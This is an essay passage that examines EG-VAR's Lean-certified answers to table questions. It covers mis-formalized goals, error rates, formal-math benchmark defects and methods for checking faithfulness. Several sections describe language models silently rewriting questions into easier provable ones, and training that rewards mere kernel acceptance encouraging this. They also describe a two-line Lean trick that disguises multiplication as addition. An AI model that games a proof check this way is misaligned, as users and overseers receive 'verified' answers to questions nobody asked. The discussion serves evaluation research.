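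Venkat and Anjali evaluated related checks on answers from databases. Besides the search for stand-in codes, they included a check that at least 85% of the distinct values in one of two linked columns also appear in the other. This check can't reveal duplicate names, because it counts each distinct value once. On the Spider benchmark, they scored each answer by how many of five attempts agreed with it, and this score ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75% of the time. With their checks added, some of which relied on a language model, the figure was about 73%, a difference within the margin of error. The checks therefore didn't clearly improve the ranking, though the comparison didn't test the data checks separately.

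The best-tested option is an AI reviewer that examines the data. Jin and Zhu's reviewer runs up to 30 rounds of queries against the database before it reports a fault. People who checked its reports found that 83% were right on BIRD and 89% on Spider 2.0-Snow. It also found 85.7% of the 161 errors from the earlier audit. Ren doesn't mention any such queries in describing the GPT-5.4 review. A reviewer that ran them would be a clear improvement, but it would still need testing on lifts.

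Independent authorship would mean that two curators write lifts for the same table without seeing each other's work. EG-VAR used models from two companies, but the second model reviewed the first one's draft. The lifts should be compared by the answers they certify, not by their wording, since Ren points out that one table can have several equally valid formalizations. This method hasn't been tested on lifts either, and BIRD's record is discouraging. BIRD used double-blind annotation followed by expert review, but most of the items that Jin and Zhu checked had errors. Two curators who both read that `rtype` is "unuseful" are likely to make the same mistake.

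A lift can also go out of date. Venkat and Anjali describe an illustrative case in which someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. A lift that counts by the location column would once have been correct, but it now gives 2 when the true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The site's identifier now shows the state.

EG-VAR freezes its lifts along with a version of the code and puts a table identifier in each lift's name. But the lifts for the original population table were apparently reused for the copies with altered figures, so the identifier doesn't seem to tie a lift to the exact contents it was written for. A stricter system could store a hash of the table with its lifts and require a new review whenever the hash changed. For a table that changes daily, that would remove most of the benefit of auditing once. A practical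 compromise would be to rerun the automatic checks after every change and require a new review only when a check fails or the columns change.

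## Formal statements that do not say what was asked

Even when every lift for a table is right, EG-VAR can certify the answer to a different question from the one asked. One of Ren's test questions asked for the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies in a table. The formalizer, the language model that translates questions into Lean, wrote a goal about the average of all the oil and gas companies. The tool computed that average, the solver wrote a valid proof, and EG-VAR certified 241.6 billion instead of the correct answer, 276.06 billion.

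This failure is called mis-formalization. The formal statement is well formed, and perhaps provable, but it doesn't say what the user asked.

### Why a proof can't rule it out

The kernel receives only a goal and a proof, not the question. Pasting the English question into the file wouldn't help, because Lean would treat it as just a string of characters. To check that the goal matches the question, the kernel would need the question's meaning in formal terms, and somebody would have to write those terms.

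Suppose someone writes a formal account $I$ of what the user meant, separate from the formal goal $G$. Lean may well be able to prove $G \Leftrightarrow I$. But a mistake in $I$ would do as much harm as a mistake in $G$, so someone still has to check $I$ against the user's meaning. A third formal account would only move the problem again, because each proof links one formal statement to another, not to what a person had in mind.

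The classic discussion of this limit is *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), from a symposium on accidental nuclear war. It begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the report doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers hadn't foreseen. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the alarm, because the specification didn't account for the moon.

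In Smith's account, every program works with a model of its subject, and a model has to leave things out to be usable. A program that calculates drug doses might model a patient's weight but not their taste in music. Logicians have an exact theory of how programs and descriptions relate to a model. Smith's main point is that nobody has a theory of how the model relates to the world, and a correctness proof doesn't address that relationship.

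It may also be unclear whose intention the formal statement should match. Smith imagines a chain in which the people want peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defence, and the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. At the end, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two and four volts on a wire. The program could do exactly what the technician intended and still be wrong for everyone else. Ren avoids this by choosing one reference reading for each question. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with that reading, which may not be what a particular user meant.

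### Where the regress stops

The regress argument doesn't apply if the thing to be matched is already formal. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* gives an example from ProofNet, a collection of mathematics exercises in Lean. In an exercise that mentions "perfect" sets, the first version of ProofNet spelled out the definition, as a closed set that equals its set of cluster points, and a later version used a definition from Lean's library. Mathematicians treat the two as interchangeable. In Lean somebody has to prove that they are equivalent, but this is an ordinary theorem whose proof the kernel can check. Similarly, a company that replaced an old database query with a Lean goal could try to prove that both always return the same result.

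Ren uses a similar idea to argue that the formalization problem will shrink as data sources become more formal. Ren ranks plain tables as needing the most work and databases with typed columns as needing less, while a source written in Lean leaves "zero gap". This is a good argument about lifts, but it doesn't cover the question, which is still in English. Even if someone rewrote the company table in Lean and defined every column precisely, a formalizer could still turn "the top 5 companies" into "the companies". To prevent this, the user would have to ask formally too, perhaps by choosing "mean", "top 5" and "market value" from menus. That would remove the translation step where the question can be misread, though users could still choose the wrong column.

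In practice the regress also stops when someone reads a formal statement and understands it. The faulty goal about oil companies contains a column name, an instruction to take the mean and a condition on the industry. A reader who knows the notation can see that "top 5" is missing without a second formal account of the question. Readers make mistakes, so their approval is evidence that a statement is faithful but doesn't prove it. That is a good reason to leave faithfulness out of the theorem, but checking it is still useful.

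In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that deductive proof applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs, which cause physical machines to do things. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, summarises him as claiming that program verification is impossible and that the US government should stop paying for it. *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal that published Fetzer's article, said that he had misrepresented the field by supposing that it promised an absolute guarantee.

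Fetzer's argument is mainly about the trusted computing base, since the kernel has to run on a real computer, which may be faulty. Smith's argument is more relevant here because it would hold even if the computer were perfect.

In a reply to Fetzer, Ladkin argues that program verification is clearly possible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification has no requirements, every program satisfies it and the proof takes one step. But the same example shows that a successful verification may establish nothing of interest.

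Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, takes a more moderate view. Proving a theorem about the real world means proving one about a mathematical model, which people can use to make predictions they then check. Nancy Leveson, in a column that egdaylight quotes, similarly writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She adds that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, which would put the worst errors outside what a proof checks.

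### How often EG-VAR's formalizer was wrong

In Ren's first benchmark, the goals were ready before the run began. The second, Tier 2, uses the same 120 questions and the same prepared lifts, but a language model has to write each goal. Converted from percentages to counts, the results are:

| Outcome | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, and matches the reference answer | 101 | 105 |
| Certified, but follows a different reading that Ren considers defensible | 5 | 5 |
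| Certified, but differs because the benchmark itself is faulty | 2 | 2 |
| Certified, but wrong because of the formalizer | 4 | 2 |
| Abstained after the kernel rejected the proofs | 3 | 6 |
| Solver or formalizer gave up | 5 | 0 |

Ren divides Sonnet's 4 formalizer errors by all 120 questions and reports an error rate of 3.3%. Users who rely on the word "Verified" need the rate among the 112 certified answers, which is 3.6%. Ren gives no confidence interval, but an exact 95% interval for 4 errors in 112 answers is 1.0% to 8.9%.

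That interval requires a random sample of what users ask, but Ren's pipeline had selected the questions for being unambiguous and had prepared suitable lifts for each one. Everyday questions would probably produce more errors.

The error rate rises to 9 in 112, or 8.0%, if the five "defensible" readings also count as errors. Ren separates these five because the formalizer recorded its choice in a field called `ambiguous_terms`, where an auditor can find it. But according to Ren's case studies, the formalizer also recorded a choice in three of the four cases that Ren counts as errors. The distinction therefore depends on Ren's judgment of the readings, not on whether the choice was logged. A user who sees only the answer gets no warning in either case.

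Some of the 101 answers that matched may also have come from bad goals. Ren counts an answer as correct if it agrees with the reference, even when the goal differs from the prepared one. Many of those goals may be good alternatives. But if a table contained only oil companies, a goal that didn't filter by industry would still give the right answer. The 4 errors are therefore a count of wrong answers, and the number of unfaithful goals could be higher.

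Ren also tried Sonnet as the formalizer on 20 questions about tables with altered figures, like the one about Egypt. All 20 certified answers followed the table, compared with 16 out of 20 for the same model with tools but no kernel. These questions only compare two things or ask which is larger, so the formalizer had few chances to go wrong.

### What the Opus figure measures

The abstract of Ren's paper gives an error rate of 1.7% for Opus, but Appendix L describes a test on only the nine questions where Sonnet had made a formalizer error or given up, not a second full run. Opus answered four of them correctly, repeated Sonnet's error on two, and abstained on one that Sonnet had gotten wrong. The appendix doesn't give the outcomes of the other two.

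If those two were also abstentions, the whole Opus column follows from adding the nine new results to Sonnet's other 111:

- Correct: 101 + 4 = 105
- Formalizer errors: 2
- Abstentions: 3 + 3 = 6
- Gave up: 0

All four numbers match the table, and the two rows in between are identical for both models. The main text also mentions only Sonnet when it describes how Ren ran the test. It is much more likely that Opus was never tested on the other 111 questions than that a full run produced the same column by coincidence.

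In that case, 1.7% is the share of questions on which both Sonnet and Opus made a formalizer error, not Opus's error rate. Opus had no chance to make a mistake on the 101 questions that Sonnet got right. A model as error-prone as Sonnet would score close to zero if its mistakes fell on different questions. The result shows that Opus avoids some of Sonnet's errors, but it can't show that Opus makes fewer errors overall.

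### The errors one by one

In the oil company case, the table's menu included an operator for the mean of the top few rows. The formalizer logged the phrase about the top five companies but still used the plain mean. Including the smaller companies lowered the answer by about 12%, which isn't enough to make anyone suspicious.

Another question was about the average prominence of mountain peaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that are at least 3,000 metres high. The formalizer kept the condition on height but replaced the condition on country with a requirement that the peak's col (the low point on the ridge to higher ground) be at least 0 metres high, which was true of every row. EG-VAR certified an average of about 2,346 metres instead of 2,606. The formalizer's log incorrectly listed a filter by country, so an auditor who read the log instead of the goal would have missed the error.

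In the third error, which concerns the top forward and the top midfielder, the formalizer chose the column for league goals over the one for total goals. Ren says the wording makes this an error, because the question asks about "total goals". But the question ends with "in the league", so someone could reasonably take it to mean all the goals each player scored in league matches. The formalizer's choice would then count as a defensible reading, which would leave 3 errors in 112 if the other classifications stayed the same.

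In the fourth case, the tool counted 9 hurricanes in September, although by Ren's description of the column, no cell should have matched exactly. The reference answer is 19, so perhaps nine cells held only the month and ten also gave a year. If the tool's equality test was faulty instead, the case isn't purely a formalizer error, because the tool is a trusted part of the system.

Ren also describes a case in which the formalizer produced an empty goal and EG-VAR abstained. The question was how many medals "(M36 + M36B1 + M36B2)" somebody had earned between May and August 1944. The prepared goal needs three sums over four months, plus their total, and Ren blames this complexity. But the M36 was an American tank destroyer, and the other two names are variants of it. Presumably the table lists vehicles and the question's writer mistook them for medals, so even a perfect translation would have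 repeated the mistake.

### Error rates in formal mathematics

Mathematicians have studied mis-formalization on a larger scale, because researchers now use language models to translate whole textbooks and problem collections into Lean. An unfaithful translation can be too weak, too strong or simply about something else:

| Change in the Lean version | Effect |
|---|---|
| Adds a condition | Weaker, because it covers fewer cases |
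| Drops part of the conclusion | Weaker, because it claims less |
| Drops a condition | Stronger, and possibly false |
| Has conditions that contradict each other | Empty, because it covers no cases |
| Gives a symbol or term another meaning | Different |

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* examined five collections of Lean problems in 13 versions, with 10,318 entries in total. Automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings and, in 398 cases, proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. Dividing these totals by 10,318 wouldn't give an error rate, because several versions contain the same problems, one problem can cause several warnings, and many warnings are false alarms.

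Looking at one version at a time is safer. FormalMath, the largest collection, has 141 proven defects in 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5% of its problems have a proven defect. The figure for the original ProofNet is at most 1.3%. ProverBench has 208 proven defects in 325 problems, but 199 of them involve improper axioms. These figures leave out most errors of meaning, which a simple program can't prove.

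Many of the warnings concern arithmetic, because Lean's conventions differ from those of ordinary mathematics. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0 in Lean, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula that looks like the one in the textbook can therefore have a different meaning in Lean.

Sometimes the original problem is wrong. One ProverBench problem claims that the whole-number solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$ satisfy

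$$x + u\sqrt{3} = (2 + \sqrt{3})^n, \quad \text{where } u = y - 2x.$$

The values $x = 0$ and $y = 1$ solve the equation and give $u = 1$, so the left side is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The powers of $2 + \sqrt{3}$ are 1, about 3.73, about 13.93 and so on, and none of them equals $\sqrt{3}$. The problem's author had swapped $x$ and $u$. The Lean version added a second mistake by leaving out the definition of $u$.

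Even specialists can misjudge whether a difference between two statements matters. The paper says that a theorem in a linear algebra exercise needs the vector space to have finite dimension, a condition the Lean version omits. This is a mistake, because the theorem holds for every vector space if one accepts the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean statement is therefore more general than the exercise and still true.

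Errors of this kind can make benchmark scores too low or too high. The paper took 20 problems with proven defects and gave them to two AI provers, which solved none. After the statements were corrected, one prover solved 3 and the other 2. Statements that are too weak raise scores, because they are easier to prove than the originals.

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, looked directly at meaning. They had AI agents translate a textbook on differential equations into Lean, then asked a language model whether each Lean statement implied the textbook's version. They did the same for two earlier projects by other teams:

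| Project | Statements judged | Judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath (their own) | 95 | 40 (42%) |
| M2F | 1,864 | 463 (25%) |
| RepoProver | 1,438 | 253 (18%) |

OpenMath had no unfinished proofs and no added axioms, so by the usual measures it was flawless.

These rates depend on the accuracy of the model that judged the statements. Two of the researchers checked 20 of its verdicts on OpenMath and agreed with all 10 "faithful" verdicts and 8 of the 10 "unfaithful" ones. If a fifth of all the "unfaithful" verdicts on OpenMath are wrong, its rate falls from 42% to about 34%, though a sample of 10 is too small to establish this. M2F's rate mostly measures how often its Lean code did not match its own description of the theorem, because for all but 30 statements the judge had only that description and not the original text.

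The confirmed errors fall into a few patterns. One definition in the textbook introduces three quantities, but the Lean version defines only one. Several theorems gained extra conditions that made them easier to prove. In the clearest case, the textbook states a result about matrices of any size $n$, but the agents proved seven theorems, for $n = 1$ to $n = 7$. All seven are correct, but they do not prove the result for larger matrices.

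EG-VAR's 3.6% is hard to compare with these higher figures because the tasks are very different. EG-VAR's formalizer chooses from a short list of operations on one table, while formalizing a textbook requires new definitions that build on each other. The measures also differ, since Ren compared answers and Meek and colleagues compared statements. The rate for questions that combine several tables would probably fall in between.

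### Empty statements and misleading notation

A theorem is *vacuous* if nothing can satisfy its conditions. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. The statement that none of them is a perfect square is true for the same reason. In Lean, a prover can derive a contradiction from such conditions and then use it to prove any conclusion.

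*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* found a case of this in CombiBench, a collection of problems about counting and arrangement. The problem involved the smallest number of steps after which a pattern repeats. The Lean version required that the pattern not repeat after any smaller number of steps, and the theorem had a trivial proof. Presumably the smaller numbers included 0, and every pattern repeats after zero steps, so no pattern could meet the condition.

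Questions about tables can go wrong in similar ways. The condition on the mountain peaks had no effect because every row met it, but a condition that no row meets can be worse. If every hurricane entry had included a year, the search for exactly "September" would have found nothing, and EG-VAR could have certified that there were 0 hurricanes in September, with a proof that looked just like the proof of a correct zero.

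A statement can also mislead because its symbols don't have their usual meaning. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives an example that takes two lines:

```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line tells Lean to treat `+` between natural numbers as multiplication. The second states that 1 × 0 = 0, which is true, but Lean displays it as `1 + 0 = 0`, even in the output of commands that print a theorem. The kernel correctly accepts the proof. The list of axioms contains nothing suspicious, and `lean4checker`, which runs stored proofs through the kernel again, reports no errors.

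EG-VAR's models can't add a line like the first one, as long as the runtime actually confines them to a goal and a proof. In ordinary Lean files, the person or program that writes the proof can often change the lines around it. Comparing the proved theorem with a separate reference statement, as comparator does, exposes the plus-sign trick but doesn't help if the reference statement is wrong.

### Proofs of the wrong open problem

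Enthusiasts have translated into Lean many of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved the Lean statement of Problem 124 without human help. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, that statement was weaker than the problem Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Work on the same collection also exposed a missing condition in Problem 56 and, in Problem 480, the condition $m \neq 0$ where the problem needed $n \neq 0$.

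Such errors are especially likely to surface when the real problem is hard. Let $f$ be the share of statements that are mis-formalized, $w$ the chance that the system proves a wrong statement, and $r$ the chance that it proves a right one. The share of proved statements that are mis-formalized is

$$\frac{f w}{f w + (1 - f)\, r}$$

For a simple question about a table, $w$ and $r$ are about equal, so the result is close to $f$. For an open problem, $r$ may be tiny. With invented values of $f = 5\%$, $w = 50\%$ and $r = 0.1\%$, about 96% of the proved statements would be the wrong ones. If an AI system quickly proves a famous conjecture, it is wise to reread the formal statement before accepting the claim.

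Language models can also cause this problem. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that they sometimes rewrite a question into one that is easier to prove, without proving that the two are the same.

Training could strengthen this habit. Ren proposes training the formalizer on the prepared goals, and the main text gives "kernel acceptance" as the reward. Taken literally, this would reward any goal that the solver can prove, and easy goals would earn the most. An appendix describes a safer version, in which the kernel compares the model's goal with the prepared one. That version needs reference goals that are themselves faithful.

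Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, asked other Lean users how to judge claims of this kind. Boris Alexeev, who has used AI to formalize solutions to about ten Erdős problems, replied that mis-formalization is the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. Timothy Chow said that a famous conjecture needs only one Lean statement, which many experts can examine over several years. He added that an ordinary referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean statement of a lemma in a new paper matches the text.

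A question asked of EG-VAR is more like the lemma. Its goal is used only once, unlike a lift, and if the user can't read Lean, perhaps nobody will look at it before EG-VAR returns the answer.

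## How faithfulness is checked, and how well

A proof can't establish that a formal statement means what the user asked, but several checks can catch statements that don't. Each check can let an unfaithful statement through (a *miss*) or reject a faithful one (a *false alarm*). In EG-VAR, a miss would produce a certified answer to the wrong question, while a false alarm would only cause an abstention.

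### One theorem, three translations

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) illustrates the problem with the extreme value theorem: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, are an example of a compact set. Lean accepts all three translations below as well formed. They are written in ordinary notation, where $K$ is a compact set of real numbers and $f$ is continuous on it.

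| Version | Extra condition | Conclusion | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $K$ is not empty | $\exists x \in K,\ \forall y \in K,\ f(y) \le f(x)$ | Yes |
| Incomplete | None | $\exists x \in K,\ \forall y \in K,\ f(y) \le f(x)$ | No |
| Trivial | $K$ is not empty | $\forall y \in K,\ \exists x \in K,\ f(y) \le f(x)$ | Yes |

In the correct version, a single point $x$ has a value at least as large as the value at every other point. The incomplete version is false for an empty set, which contains no point $x$. The trivial version lets $x$ depend on $y$, so it requires only that for each point $y$ some point $x$ has a value at least as large, and $x = y$ always works. The kernel would accept a proof of the trivial version as readily as a proof of the real theorem.

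The English sentence also omits "not empty", a condition mathematicians take for granted. The incomplete version therefore matches the English wording most closely, so a check that compares wording may accept it and reject the correct version.

### Asking a model directly

In the simplest check, a language model compares the English with the Lean and judges whether they agree. A careful comparison should reveal the swapped quantifiers in the trivial version. Whether it reveals the missing condition depends on whether the model takes the convention into account.

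In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) tested how well language models judge whether Lean statements are correct. They used 471 statements about special functions, mostly formulas from a reference work published by NIST, the US standards institute. GPT-5.5 missed 28 of the 289 incorrect statements (9.7%) and wrongly flagged 17.6% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 72 (24.9%) and wrongly flagged 12.1%. Judging statements in batches of 16 saved money but increased GPT-5.5's misses from 28 to 45.

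Mei and Douglas report a different number, the share of incorrect statements among those a judge accepts, which was 15.7% for GPT-5.5. This figure depends heavily on how many of the statements given to the judge are incorrect. Most of theirs were, and the same judge would have a much lower percentage on a collection with few errors.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find the specific defects in a formal statement as well as judge whether the whole statement is faithful. Four experts in Lean and mathematics spent about eight person-months on 460 pairs of statements, marking which English phrases correspond to which pieces of Lean and which of these matches are wrong. Eight models then did the same task with the relevant textbook passages supplied. GPT-6 Astra, the best at finding defects, judged whole statements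 with 93.1% accuracy, averaged over the faithful and unfaithful ones. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more.

The 93.1% is the relevant figure for a system that only has to reject bad statements. The other figures matter if a model has to repair the statement, because fixing the one defect it reported can leave another in place.

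Feng and colleagues also withheld the textbook passages for 146 pairs. In 85 of these, the remaining text supported one reading that made the Lean faithful and another that made it unfaithful, so the right verdict was "undecidable". Astra gave that verdict only 28.2% of the time. For 52 of the 85, it judged both readings correctly when they were spelled out, but without the context it missed the ambiguity and gave a definite verdict in all three attempts. EG-VAR's question about "which time" had the lowest magnitude is ambiguous in the same way, so a judge might approve the goal only because it made the same guess as the formalizer.

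### Translating back into English

A judge that has just read "sort a list" is biased toward reading the formal statement as being about sorting. *Back-translation* is meant to avoid this bias by splitting the job between two models. One sees only the formal statement and describes it in English, and the other compares this description with the original.

The trivial version should translate back to "for every point in the set, some point in the set has a value at least as large", which plainly isn't about a maximum. The translator might instead recognise the famous theorem from its ingredients and write it down from memory. The incomplete version would probably pass the check, because an accurate translation of it is almost identical to the original sentence.

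Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, tested the method on 3,234 pairs in four formal languages, including Lean. They labelled most pairs by construction. They took a formal statement presumed faithful, damaged it, for example by negating it or changing a number, and labelled the result unfaithful. A judge could do well on such a test just by spotting edited statements, so 1,029 pairs contain harmless edits, such as adding "and true". For Lean, they kept a harmless edit only if Lean could prove the two forms equivalent.

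Claude Haiku 4.5 did the translating and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the judging. The comparison that matters most is with Sonnet alone, given the same list of harmless edits and typical errors. Back-translation scored higher in all four languages. On Lean, the average of the two success rates (faithful statements accepted and unfaithful ones caught) rose from 83.2% to 87.9%. But that average hides a trade:

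| Lean statements | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet alone, with the list | 4.1% | about 29.5% |
| Back-translation | 11.6% | about 12.6% |

The misses nearly tripled. This trade might suit a library that needs to keep most of its statements, but it does not suit a system meant to abstain rather than be wrong.

Keeping the translator blind helps. When Amster and colleagues let it see the original, the share of unfaithful statements caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. The case for back-translation as a whole is less clear, and its benefit seems to be largest when the judge is weak. With a stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, back-translation scored 95.2% on Lean when the judge also saw the formal statement, against 95.6% when the judge had the list but no back-translation. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, Mathesis, on Lean statements written by a model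 and labelled by people. Back-translation scored 0.65 there and direct judging 0.85 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

### Testing with numbers

Mei and Douglas add two mechanical checks to the model judges. The first applies to formulas such as

$$\Gamma(s)\,\Gamma(1-s) = \frac{\pi}{\sin(\pi s)}$$

A program converts the Lean statement into calculations in a Python library, picks values of $s$ from the stated range, and compares the two sides. This detects a wrong sign at almost any value of $s$. It misses a range that is too narrow, because the formula holds at every point the program tries. It also usually misses a range that wrongly includes a few isolated points.

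This check can find errors that a faithful translation preserves. One problem in a collection called Beyond Compilation claims that, for certain functions $f$, a single constant $C$ satisfies a bound for every whole number $m$ and every $z$ with $|z| \le 1$. For $f(z) = e^z$ and $m = 1$, the bound becomes

$$|z| \le C\,|z|^2,$$

which requires $C \ge 1/|z|$. No constant can satisfy this as $z$ approaches zero. Every model judge in the study approved the Lean version, and as a translation it was indeed faithful. Only the numerical check flagged it.

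The program can't handle the extreme value theorem, which is about arbitrary functions, but a similar test could try small finite sets. That test would refute the incomplete version if it included the empty set. The trivial version would pass every such test because it is true.

### Looking for empty statements

The other mechanical check looks for vacuous theorems and needs the finished proof as well as the statement. A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the theorem's conditions contradict each other.

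Mei and Douglas added the check after a problem with a formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The source lists the zeros by absolute value, but the Lean version listed them by real part, starting from the smallest. No such list exists, because there are zeros with real parts as close to 0 as you like, so the conditions in the Lean version were contradictory. The proof still compiled, and all the model judges in the comparison approved the statement.

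This placeholder test wouldn't catch either bad version of the extreme value theorem. The incomplete version is false, so it has no proof to test. The trivial version has consistent conditions, and its proof depends on its conclusion. But that proof never uses the conditions that $f$ is continuous and $K$ is compact, so a program that listed unused conditions would expose it.

Mei and Douglas then combined everything, rejecting a statement if direct judging, back-translation or either mechanical check raised an objection. Converted into misses and false alarms, their results are:

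| Collection | GPT-5.5 alone: misses | GPT-5.5 alone: false alarms | All checks: misses | All checks: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 9.7% | 17.6% | 1.7% | 45.1% |
| ProofNet | 12.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| Beyond Compilation | 9.4% | 11.4% | 2.8% | 38.4% |

The labels limit what these figures can show. Mei and Douglas's own special-functions collection includes 100 errors from their project's log. Their numerical or vacuity check originally found 76 of these, so the combined method starts with an advantage. The ProofNet labels come from a separate expert audit. For Beyond Compilation, another language model, GPT-5.2, supplied the labels, so statements with errors that models tend to overlook may be labeled correct.

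That seems to have happened. Experts reviewed the statements labelled "correct" in Beyond Compilation that the combined method had flagged, and found that 61 had real defects and 35 were false alarms. Most of the defects (43) were in the English source, so a judge that had called those translations faithful was right. Among the errors already labelled in the two outside collections, the mechanical checks caught only four that the model judges had missed. Their main value is in finding errors that nobody had labelled.

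### Trying to prove the opposite

A program can check a translation by searching for a proof of the formal statement and a proof of its negation. It can prove the negation of the incomplete version by taking $K$ to be empty. Since the original theorem is known to be true, this translation must be wrong. The trivial version would pass this check because it is provable.

Inferring a mistranslation from a proof requires knowing whether the original claim is true. If a user asks EG-VAR whether Egypt has more people than Yemen, a proof of "no" may be the right answer, so it is no reason to suspect the translation.

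*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the formalizer on claims already known to be true or false. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked error-free, and used GPT-5.2 to make a false version of each. A faithful formalizer should turn the true steps into provable statements and the false steps into refutable ones. If the formal version of a false step has a proof, the formalizer has changed the meaning, which they call *silent correction*.

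In one example, the formalizer Kimina translated a true and a false version of a step involving a number $x$ with $3^x = 5$. It correctly declared $x$ to be a real number in the true version, but declared it to be a whole number in the false one. No whole number satisfies that equation, so the false claim followed automatically from the contradiction.

Cornish and colleagues tested four formalizers trained specifically for Lean and four general-purpose models. All four specialized formalizers often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of them at formalizing true steps, did so most often on the three harder sets of problems. The general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so much less often. Training that rewards provable statements probably explains the difference. Ren proposes rewarding EG-VAR's formalizer for goals that the solver can prove, which risks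 encouraging the same silent corrections.

The labels seem good. Three language models judged 97.8% of the altered steps to be false, and people who checked 219 items agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict on 95.9% of them. But the test can miss a great deal. Cornish and colleagues point out that a formalizer would get a perfect score if it turned every true step into $0 = 0$ and every false one into $0 = 1$.

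### Comparing independent translations

Two formalizers can translate the same sentence separately, and a prover can then test whether the translations are equivalent. Amster and colleagues describe a similar system by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, which translates a statute into logic, back into English and into logic again. An automatic solver then compares the two formal versions.

If one formalizer wrote the correct extreme value theorem and the other wrote the incomplete one, Lean could prove that they differ, because one is true and the other false. But if the second formalizer wrote the trivial version, Lean could prove the two equivalent, because both are theorems. Any two theorems are logically equivalent, even "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes", since each follows from no premises.

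This is a problem for Mohammad and Sheikh's own method. Their definition counts a translation as faithful if Lean can prove it equivalent to versions that competent mathematicians would accept, so the trivial version qualifies. The method generates test statements, called probes, from the English. It checks which probes follow from the translation and which imply it, then compares the results with what a reader of the English would expect.

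They tested it on a collection called DriftBench, which they made by damaging statements from Lean's mathematical library according to fixed rules. These are the shares of errors caught when each method flagged about 3% of the faithful statements:

| Method | Errors in conditions | Errors in quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting what doesn't type-check | 5% | 7% |
| Rejecting what a short proof search can't prove | 62% | 46% |
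| Back-translation | 61% | 66% |
| Direct judgment by a model | 67% | 74% |
| Probes | 93% | 94% |

The short proof search apparently proved 54% of the statements with quantifier errors, so at least 48% were provable and still flagged by the probes. This couldn't happen with a perfect prover, because a provable statement would imply the same probes as the correct theorem. The method's success must therefore depend on its 30-second limit for each search. Within that time, Lean can presumably derive useful consequences from the real theorem but not from a trivial one. This may be a good rule of thumb, since on 384 model translations labelled by two experts, the method agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with each other. Beyond some point, a stronger prover should make the method worse, though Mohammad and Sheikh expect one to improve it.

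The paper also reports two figures inconsistently. The 41.2% detection rate is for type-checking in the abstract but for proof search in the results. The category totals for DriftBench add up to 2,132 pairs, not the stated 2,183.

A better comparison would drop the theorem's conditions and check whether the two conclusions agree for every set and function. For example, $f(x) = x$ has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, so the correct conclusion fails, while the trivial one still holds. A similar check for EG-VAR would run two goals on several altered copies of the table. The average for the top five oil companies would differ from the average for all of them on almost any copy.

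Here is how the checks handle the two bad versions of the theorem:

| Check | Incomplete version | Trivial version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment | Depends on knowing the convention | Should catch it |
| Back-translation | Probably misses it | Should catch it |
| Testing examples | Catches it if the empty set is included | Misses it |
| Placeholder test for vacuity | Has no proof to test | Misses it |
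| Proving the negation | Catches it | Misses it |
| Proving equivalence to a correct translation | Catches it | Misses it |

Checks that rely on reading and checks that rely on truth have nearly opposite weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both.

### What a person still has to read

Readers who want to check a Lean theorem for themselves need to know which definitions its meaning depends on. OathTech's *lean-tcb* lists them. It starts from the theorem's statement and follows every name it finds. It also follows the names in the body of each definition, because the body determines what the defined word means, but it ignores the proofs of theorems, because the kernel checks those.

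OathTech's example is a theorem that 2 is prime, using custom definitions of "prime" and "divides". The tool lists three things to read: the theorem's statement and the two definitions. It also counts 36 dependencies in Lean's library but leaves them off this list. If the definition of "prime" accidentally allowed 1, a reader would find out by reading the three listed items.

The name `lean-tcb` can be confusing because Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* uses "trusted code base" for the source code of the proof checkers, whereas `lean-tcb` lists what a person must read to know what a theorem means. A reader needs confidence in both the checkers and the listed material.

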